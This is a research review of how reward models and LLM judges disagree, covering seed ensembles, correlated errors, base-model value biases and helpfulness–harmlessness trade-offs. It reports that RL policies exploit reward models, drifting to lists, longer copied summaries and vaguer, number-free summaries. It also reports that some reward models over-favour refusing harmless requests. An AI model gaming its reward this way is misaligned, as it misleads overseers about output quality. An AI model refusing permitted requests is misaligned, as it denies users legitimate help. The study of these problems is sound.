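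In reinforcement learning, varying the pretraining seed mattered more. With the weak penalty, single 220-million-parameter reward models led to a score of −0.35, ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds led to 0.04, and ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds led to 1.22.

These results help reconcile two earlier studies. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, reported negative results with ensembles and suspected that the members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed supports that suspicion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more positive conclusion, but it used simulated preference labels, while the Google team used human ones. Simulated labels may lack some biases of human labels, such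 as a slight preference for longer answers, which every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate.

### Errors that all copies share

Averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes. The Google team looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had pushed responses far from anything in the preference data, and found five of them in ensembles and single models alike:

- Helpfulness: the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
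- Summaries: length doubled, and so did the longest stretch of text that matched the original post.
- Factual consistency: summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

Some of these errors came from patterns in the preference data. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified both tendencies. The lists are harder to explain, since about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. They are also the least clear case of an error, because no human rated the new answers and some people like lists. Still, the reward models agreed in favoring lists, although nothing obvious in the human labels supported that preference.

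Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss such errors because their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. The members' scores then stay close together, so the spread is smallest where there is the least training data to support them. The spread is a useful warning on close calls among familiar inputs, where the members tend to disagree.

Other ways of estimating uncertainty have not clearly solved this. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante et al., 2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice mattered less than the base model's size and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

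### How many independent votes an ensemble contains

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses how much shared errors cost. Take n voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r. The variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. They therefore carry as much information as this number of independent voters:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

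The result is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so adding voters with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from a majority of independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

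The same formula gives a rough estimate for the Google reward models. If two models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, they disagree on 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of pairs. With p = 0.308, the 18.8% flip rate between models with different pretraining seeds gives r = 0.56, so five such models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With a shared pretraining seed, r is 0.67 and five models are equivalent to about 1.4. This is consistent with the modest gains in the win-rate table.

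An "error" here means a mismatch with one rater's label. If that rater had an unusual opinion, all five models count as wrong together, even if they correctly predicted what most people would prefer. Noisy labels therefore make reward models' errors look more correlated than they are.

Several recent studies measure the correlation for LLM judges, which are built from the same kinds of base models as reward models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on preference pairs from RewardBench 2 and other datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations to check labels for online shopping.

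| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel contributed only 0.11 of a vote.

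The strongest judges had the most correlated errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found, across more than 350 language models, that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

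When choosing a panel, accuracy often matters more than variety. Three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote with only 1.4 effective votes, while a mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models reached 91.5% with 3.8 effective votes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models make the same error. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept the same false claim with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2% of false claims. Keeping r at 0.36 and halving p to 10% reduces them to 4.2%.

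Their measurements on 15 open models support this. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to detect true claims, then paired them. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate at which both members of a pair accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

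### What agreement is worth as evidence

The Google figures also imply that when two reward models agree, they match the human label 74% of the time, compared with 69% for each model alone. If their errors were independent, they would match it 83% of the time when they agreed. The models disagree on 19% of pairs, and exactly one of them matches the label on each of those pairs, which accounts for about 9 points of each model's 69. Both therefore match the label on about 60% of all pairs, out of the 81% on which they agree.

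If a second reward model agrees with the first, the chance that the first matches the label rises from 69% to 74%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 50%. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, which is only weak evidence that the ranking is correct. Agreement is probably somewhat stronger evidence than these numbers imply, because the labels are noisy.

The level of agreement between copies can't reveal faults in the preference data, because every copy learned from the same data. Suppose five reward models with different seeds score the refusal above the fasting plan. The refusal may be the better response, or the labelers may have been instructed to send people to an expert. In the second case, a hundred more seeds would produce the same ranking.

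## How far apart are published reward models, and how much of the gap comes from the base model?

Copies of one reward model that differ only in their seeds rank about 14 to 19% of response pairs in opposite orders. Published reward models disagree more often, and they also differ in base model, preference data and training method. Developers rarely change only one of these, so it is harder to tell which is responsible for the disagreement.

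The base model is a plausible cause of the disagreement because it supplies nearly all of a reward model's weights. Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies by a team at Oxford.

### Every one-word answer to one question

In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, nine from the top twenty and the best 2-billion-parameter model. Six are built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The team had each model score every possible single-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a fragment of computer code. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so the team could rank all of them.

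Two of the ten models come from the same developer's GRM series:

| | Gemma-based model (2 billion parameters) | Llama-based model (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | love | freedom |
| Other high-scoring answers | felicity, wonder, hope, joy | love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity |
| Lowest-scoring answers | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

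The two models' rankings differ mainly in emphasis at the top, where "love" also does well with the Llama-based model, but have little in common at the bottom. The team suggested that the Gemma-based model shows more influence from harmlessness training and the Llama-based one more from helpfulness training. But the team's follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), notes that the developer trained both on the same preference data, so a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels can't explain the contrast. It could still come from the base model, the model's size or chance.

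Both models also gave very low scores to some names for minority groups. The 2025 study suggests that such names appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe training examples. Comparing the two models would not reveal this problem, because they share it.

### What predicts how similar two models are

The team calculated Kendall's tau between the token rankings for all 45 pairs of models. Every correlation was positive, but they varied widely. To find out why, the team compared the correlations with four measures of similarity between models: shared base model, shared developer, closeness in size, and closeness in RewardBench rank. Closeness in rank was 1 / (1 + difference in rank), which gives 0.5 for adjacent models and 0.09 for models ten places apart.

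Each of the four measures predicted similarity on its own, and a shared base model explained 27% of the variance. In a regression with all four, RewardBench rank accounted for most of what the others had explained. The best regression included only rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variance.

Taken at face value, the coefficient of 0.05 means that sharing a base model raises tau by 0.05, which lowers the flip rate by 2.5 percentage points. The flip rate would be about 14 points lower for two models in neighboring ranks than for two models ten places apart.

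This probably understates the role of the base model, because rank and base model are correlated. The three large Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and the six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th, so closeness in rank already indicates whether two models share a base. Rank is also unlikely to be the cause, since two models can earn the same score with different errors. Ten models are too few to separate these factors, and the effect of the base model was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the regression with all four measures.

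### Ranking 7,530 things

Many single tokens are meaningless as answers, so Christian and colleagues also used items that people had ranked. The items came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two things from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons among 7,530 items. The team used the ten reward models to score every item as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing, person or concept.

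| Comparison | Mean tau | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models | 0.55 | 22.5% |
| A reward model and the human ranking | 0.29 (from 0.22 to 0.39) | 35.5% (from 30.5% to 39%) |

Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Others ranked "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" or the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The human favorite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 across the models.

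The reward models agree with each other more than with people, partly because they share biases. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. But 35.5% is not an error rate, because the website's users saw pictures, answered a question about their own ranking and were not a representative sample. Some items had only six comparisons, so their places in the human ranking are unreliable, which lowers every model's correlation with it.

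### Agency and communion

To test whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" is part of a pattern, the 2026 study used two broad dimensions from psychology: agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The team expanded the word stems in a published dictionary of both dimensions into 963 words and used the nouns for its main test.

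It also replaced the single question with 54 prompts. Of these, 27 are positive and combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of requesting a one-word answer. The other 27 ask for the worst thing in the same ways.

On the positive prompts, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. This suggests that the models differ in which things they treat as good. If the Llama-based models gave agency words higher scores whatever the question, those words would rank higher on both kinds of prompt. Reward models can have biases of that kind. They tend to score common words higher, and in the 2025 study, seven of the ten models did so even when the prompt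 asked for the worst thing.

The differences were moderate, with a standardized effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups' values follow bell curves, a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they favor agency only by comparison with Gemma-based models.

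A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect which words a model scores highly regardless of the prompt.

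### Traces in the base models

If reward models inherit these differences, the base models should show them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

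A second test asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model changes its probabilities p(y|x) into

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ × log(q(y|x) / p(y|x)) + C(x).

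The constant C(x) is arbitrary for each prompt, as in Bradley-Terry training. The formula works for any two language models, so one can treat Llama as if it were Gemma trained with an unknown reward, and then calculate that reward.

Raw log ratios give too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore multiplied each one by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

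A meaningless token with probability 0.000001 in Gemma and 0.0001 in Llama would have a log ratio of 4.6 but a weighted score of only about 0.0002. A word with probability 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama would have a log ratio of just 1.6 but a weighted score of 0.48. To check the weighted score, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority and, using the score, identified all ten.

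For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens that the two models share, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting symbol. The team then compared all 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every one. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models don't appear to remove it.

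These results trace the difference to the base models but don't show how it carries over into a reward model's scores. The scoring head takes the base model's internal state as input, not its word probabilities, but that state probably already encodes some of the same associations.

### Same preference data, different base models

Comparing published models can't show how much of the difference remains after reward training, because their data and methods vary. The Oxford team therefore trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a developer of reward models, and others used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. Every 1,000 training steps, the team saved each model and used it to score the whole vocabulary again.

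With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then leveled off without closing. The models moved toward each other, as the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision".

After the average gap leveled off, further training on the same data continued to reorder tokens but did not close the gap. For the Llama-based model, tau between the ranking at step 4,000 and the final ranking was about 0.75, so roughly one token pair in eight changed order between those two points.

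More preference data helped, and it mattered little which collection the data came from. With about 100,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models largely closed. Two other results limit this conclusion:

- A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained with 106,000 pairs.
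- The published GRM models showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve more of the base model's associations.

The team fixed the random seeds in its controlled runs, so those runs don't show how much the gap varies from seed to seed. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gap, because it has the same direction in the controlled runs, the ten published models and the base models.

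*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in language models. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. They then asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the model put on being informative and on being kind. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to affect them more than the feedback data or the training method did.

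### From single words to whole answers

The Oxford experiments provide little direct evidence about helpfulness. They cover only three families of base models, and most of the evidence compares two. The answers are single words, while people mostly judge explanations, plans and refusals. A search for longer high-scoring answers produced similar themes, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings that no assistant would write. A Llama-based model might favor the fasting plan because it respects the user's choice, and a Gemma-based model might favor the refusal because it shows care, but nobody has tested this.

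Malik and colleagues scored complete responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The pattern held when the team separated the reward models by training data. The flip rate between two published reward models therefore depends partly on which language models wrote the responses.

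The same team trained reward models from several base models on two sets of preference data. The Tulu set has 270,000 comparisons labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork set has 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets. The table gives accuracy on three RewardBench 2 domains for the best model with each combination:

| Preference data | Base model | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
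| Tulu | Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3% | 71.3% | 81.1% |
| Tulu | Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Tulu | Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Skywork | Tulu 8B SFT | 62.9% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Skywork | Qwen 7B Instruct | 60.6% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Skywork | Llama 8B Instruct | 62.5% | 92.3% | 92.0% |

Changing the preference data while keeping the base model shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points on Factuality and 7 to 22 on Focus. Changing the base model while keeping the data made less difference, at most 6 points on Factuality and 10 on Focus. On Safety, the base model mattered at least as much as the data, shifting accuracy by about 8 points compared with 5 to 7 for the data.

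The order of the Safety scores could be due to chance, because the scores are close and Safety scores also vary by several points between seeds. Still, an 8-point gap means that the Llama-based and Qwen-based models disagreed on at least 37 of the 450 items. This domain covers when to comply with or refuse requests related to harmful uses, so the gap may partly reflect how readily each model favors refusals.

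Some of this inheritance comes from training after pretraining. When Malik and colleagues built reward models on Tulu models from successive stages of training, Safety accuracy fell from 89.8% for the earliest stage to about 86% for the later ones. They note that such changes match the base models' own abilities.

Published reward models also draw on few base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Average disagreement between models on such a leaderboard therefore probably understates how much reward models from different base-model families disagree.

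### Three published models on the same responses

The highest flip rates come from a comparison of complete responses. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which gives 45 pairs of responses per prompt. They ranked the responses with the reward model UltraRM-13B and two Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen3 8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B.

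| Comparison | Flip rate | Tau | Same top response out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 0.38 | 35.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 0.19 | 19.7% |
| Unrelated rankings | 50% | 0 | 10% |

With best-of-10 sampling, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen would select different responses for about four prompts in five. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a flip rate of 40.3% implies a correlation of 0.30 between the two models' score gaps, and 31.0% implies 0.56. The correlation was 0.83 for copies with different pretraining seeds, but this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different responses. All ten responses to a prompt came from the same language model and may have been very similar, in which case many flips would be between near-ties.

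Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different preference datasets and annotators, but they did not test this. The two Skywork models differ in both base model and preference data. Skywork-Qwen belongs to a newer generation, trained on a collection called SynPref-40M (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). We therefore can't tell how much the base model contributed to Skywork-Qwen's higher flip rate.

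Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, asked which model is right when published reward models disagree. For each pair among ten reward models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' rescaled score gaps differed most, then had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better response. Its choice matched that of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model 91.6% of the time, but that of Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model only 24.9% of the time.

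Standard benchmarks rank the two models in the opposite order. The newer Llama-based model averages 85.8 across seven of them, and the Gemma-based one averages 70.5. Luo and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can overestimate how well a model handles new cases. Their test relies on a single LLM judge and on each model's most extreme disagreements, so it doesn't settle which model is better overall. The two models also differ in size, data and base model.

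### Why a systematic lean is neither noise nor indeterminacy

Inherited bias is a systematic lean that a reward model takes over from its base model. To see how it differs from training noise, think of the gap between a model's scores for two responses as the sum of three parts:

score gap = what the preference data teach + the base model's lean + the effect of the seed.

Averaging over seeds reduces only the disagreement that comes from the seeds. The average of a hundred Llama-based models trained on the Skywork data would presumably still rank agency words higher than the average of a hundred Gemma-based ones.

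The pretraining seeds in the Google experiment are a borderline case. If a developer has only one base model, its quirks persist through every reward training run, but repeating the pretraining would change them at random. The difference between Llama and Gemma recurs across model sizes and releases, so it probably comes from something the models within each family share, such as training text.

Averaging across families would reduce the lean only to the extent that the families lean to opposite sides of what people prefer. The experiments don't show whether they do, because they compare Llama-based and Gemma-based models with each other, not with human judgment. Adding a Qwen-based model would shift the average toward communion, which could move it closer to what people prefer or further away.

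A systematic lean also doesn't show that "helpful" or "harmless" is indeterminate, meaning that nothing in the word's meaning or use settles whether it applies. Differences in the text used to train their base models could make two reward models disagree even about a question with a clear answer. For agency and communion words, more labels brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based models closer together, so at least part of that gap came from training on too few human judgments, not from inconsistency in those judgments.

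But inherited bias can affect a ranking most when the preference data provide little evidence about how to rank the responses. The data may contain few similar pairs, or raters may have split evenly on them. An even split could come from careless labeling, differences in taste or a question that has no settled answer. If a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model disagreed about the fasting plan because of their base models, that would suggest that the labels gave them little guidance, but it wouldn't show why.

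## Do reward models disagree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness?

Two reward models that disagree about the fasting plan may differ over how helpful it is, how harmful it is, or how to weigh the two. To test whether harmlessness causes more disagreement than helpfulness, a study would need to score helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs with the same reward models, use pairs that human raters find equally hard, and report a separate flip rate for each quality. No published study appears to do all three. Indirect evidence suggests that published models do disagree more about harmlessness, largely because some score refusals higher and others score answers higher.

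### Why the pairs must be equally hard

When two responses are nearly equal in helpfulness or harmlessness, their ranking on that quality is easy to reverse. A study's choice of response pairs could therefore make either quality look more contested. Raters for the RMB benchmark agreed on 86% of harmlessness judgments and 70% of helpfulness judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was lower on safety (66.5%) than on helpfulness (69.0%).

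*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) comes close to comparing disagreement about harmlessness and helpfulness on the same models. Ten identically trained reward models scored the pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better response in each pair, the median variance across the ten models was 5.14 on Safety and 3.81 on Chat. Raw scores include arbitrary constants, so the higher variance on Safety doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement about harmlessness. Subtracting one response's score from the other's removes those constants, and this difference varied most on Chat, with a mean variance of 2.37. Neither measure is a flip rate, and models that differ only by chance can't show how much published models disagree.

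### Separate scores on RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight scalar reward models and 11 LLM judges on about 10,000 helpfulness pairs and 7,000 harmlessness pairs. Most prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then graded the responses against them. The table shows how often the eight reward models agreed with GPT-4's ranking.

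| Reward model | Helpfulness | Rank | Harmlessness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 81.8% | 1 | 69.3% | 5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 78.7% | 2 | 66.3% | 7 |
| InternLM2 7B | 78.2% | 3 | 71.2% | 4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 78.1% | 4 | 75.9% | 2 |
| Starling 34B | 77.4% | 5 | 79.5% | 1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 76.3% | 6 | 67.0% | 6 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 65.3% | 7 | 72.1% | 3 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B | 56.2% | 8 | 54.5% | 8 |

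The reward models averaged 74% on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness, even though people agreed with each other more about harmlessness. Noisier labels probably don't explain the lower harmlessness score, because GPT-4 matched human raters slightly more often on harmlessness (78%) than on helpfulness (75%).

Less accurate models can disagree more often. If errors were independent, two average models would disagree on about 42% of the harmlessness pairs and 38% of the helpfulness pairs. But the models may share many errors. The differences in accuracy between models guarantee an average disagreement of only about 9% on either quality, so RMB's scores are weak evidence that models disagree more about one than the other.

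Results by topic are more suggestive. The strongest models did about equally well on most helpfulness tasks, but their accuracy on harmlessness depended heavily on the topic. In scenarios involving sex, some scored above 70% and others below chance, so models from these two groups must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the items. All the strongest models did poorly on privacy and intellectual property. They tended to do well on specialized advice, which includes medical questions like the one about fasting.

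Zhou and colleagues also found that few models are good at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. They ranked ten strong models on each and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. This probably overstates the conflict. A model that is weak on one quality can only be among the strongest overall if it does well on the other, so picking strong models tends to produce a negative correlation. Across all 19 models, the same scores have a rank correlation of about +0.55.

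### Refusal profiles on RewardBench

Published models differ more on RewardBench's Safety section. Lambert and colleagues described three patterns: some models favor refusals only where they are appropriate, some favor refusals too often, and some favor answers even to dangerous requests. The table shows how often six models scored the refusal above the answer.

| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
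|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 93% | 97% | 13% |
| Starling 34B | 84% | 97% | 6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93% | 83% | 58% |
| Ziya 7B | 39% | 69% | 10% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25% | 61% | 8% |
| UltraRM 13B | 18% | 21% | 5% |

Lambert and colleagues say the Qwen model tends to choose refusal for every request. This slightly overstates the pattern, since the model ranked the answer above the refusal on 42% of the harmless prompts. UltraRM comes closer to the opposite extreme of favoring an answer to every request, which they attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

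The same six models have detailed results on Chat Hard, whose trick questions mostly concern ordinary requests. This allows a rough comparison of the two qualities on the same models, using the least disagreement that their subset accuracies allow:

| Models compared | Least disagreement, Safety | Least disagreement, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 and UltraRM | 49% | 22% |
| ArmoRM and UltraRM | 38% | 18% |
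| ArmoRM and Starling | 7% | 23% |
| Average of all 15 pairings | 28% | 19% |

On average, these models disagree more on Safety. But ArmoRM and Starling, which both refuse mostly where they should, have a much lower minimum on Safety than on Chat Hard. The extra disagreement on Safety seems to come mainly from combining models with different refusal patterns.

This comparison is limited because the figures are only minimums and nobody matched the two sections for difficulty. Lambert and colleagues also picked these models to illustrate contrasts, so randomly chosen models would probably differ less.

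### Five ways to answer a risky request

Most Safety pairs offer a choice between a refusal and an answer, but an assistant has other options. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five:

- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information. Response B to the fasting question is close to this.
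- Partial compliance gives general information, with no specific steps and no mention of refusing.
- Full compliance answers the question.

Five published reward models scored all five kinds of response, and GPT-4o served as an LLM judge. Each query came in three versions: alone, with a benign motive and with a malicious one. For 45 queries that look harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, most of the models ranked the responses differently depending on the motive. Full and partial compliance ranked highest when the motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals ranked highest when it was malicious.

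The models disagreed on 440 queries that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Two reward models, QRM-Gemma and Tulu 2.5, ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower. Full compliance is hard to defend when the motive is malicious, so at least part of this disagreement looks like error. Differences in base model can't fully explain it, because QRM-Gemma and a Skywork model that ranked compliance lower both use Gemma 2 27B.

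Zheng and colleagues also asked 480 people to rate responses on seven-point scales. Each person played the part of a user with a benign motive for some queries and a malicious one for others. These are the average ratings:

| Response | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 5.34 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 4.25 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 4.51 |
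| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 3.60 |

People preferred partial compliance to any kind of refusal, but the reward models often ranked it last among the alternatives to full compliance. Several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The study suggests that these rankings help explain why chatbots rarely use partial compliance.

The ratings don't show which reward models were right about the harmful-looking queries, because participants saw only queries that look harmless. The team had also screened the responses for harmful content. And participants rated them as users, while the harm from a malicious request often falls on someone else.

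### Disagreement about the trade-off

A reward model that ranks a fully compliant response first may have learned that the response does little harm, or it may give harm little weight. These are different kinds of disagreement, and a single score doesn't distinguish them.

The fasting question shows the difference. Imagine that a reward model's overall score is a weighted average of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, with weight w on helpfulness. Two such models both score the plan 2 points higher on helpfulness and the refusal 1 point higher on harmlessness. For each model, the overall gap in favor of the plan is

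2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

The plan scores higher if w is more than one third. The gap is 0.5 when w = 0.5 and −0.4 when w = 0.2, so the models rank the responses in opposite orders even though they agree completely about how helpful and how harmless each one is.

Reward models could also disagree about harmlessness itself. Some raters might judge a refusal to provide a fasting plan more harmful than the plan, because a user who gets no plan may fast anyway without knowing when to stop. A model trained on their labels might score the plan higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and would then prefer it however it weighted the two. Raters can disagree about helpfulness too, since the most useful response to a user with diabetes may be to send them to a doctor.

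The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness matters only when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. This is common in safety tests, where answering a dangerous request usually helps the user more than refusing but also does more harm. Much of the measured disagreement about harmlessness may therefore be disagreement about how to weigh it against helpfulness.

Tanwar and Atanasova's models trained only on harmlessness labels ranked the refusal higher on 99% of prompts that should be refused, while those trained only on helpfulness labels did so on 12%. On prompts that should be answered, the helpfulness models ranked the answer higher 91% of the time, compared with 6% for the harmlessness models. On average, the two kinds of model must have disagreed on at least 86% of these pairs, even though they started from the same base models. Because they had learned to judge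 different qualities, these results are only weak evidence of how much two models would disagree if both were judging harmlessness.

In *Safe RLHF*, agreement among human raters was 61.7% when they gave one overall preference, 5 to 7 points lower than when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This small drop could be because raters also differed about how to balance help against harm, but the overall question may simply have been vaguer.

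### Do the two scores measure separate things?

Comparing models that score helpfulness and harmlessness separately could distinguish the kinds of disagreement, but only if the scores measure what their names suggest. Training often mixes the two. Meta, for example, trained the safety reward model for *Llama 2* on a mixture that was 10% helpfulness data. RMB's harmlessness grades also reflect some helpfulness, because a refusal that offers guidance ranks above an equally harmless one that does not.

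ArmoRM gives each response 19 named scores, including helpfulness, safety and harmlessness, and a small network weights them according to the prompt. A 2026 forum post by a single author analyzed these scores for 1,600 responses from Anthropic's preference data and found a rank correlation of 0.71 between helpfulness and safety. The analysis pooled responses to different prompts, so some of this correlation may reflect differences between prompts.

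The post also used 200 pairs of responses whose human ratings differed clearly on helpfulness but little on four other qualities. ArmoRM's helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful response in 67% of pairs, while its safety and harmlessness scores were each higher for that response in 71%. The difference of eight pairs could easily be chance, but the result is no evidence that the helpfulness score detects helpfulness better than the other two. The four qualities did not include safety, so the more helpful responses may also have been safer.

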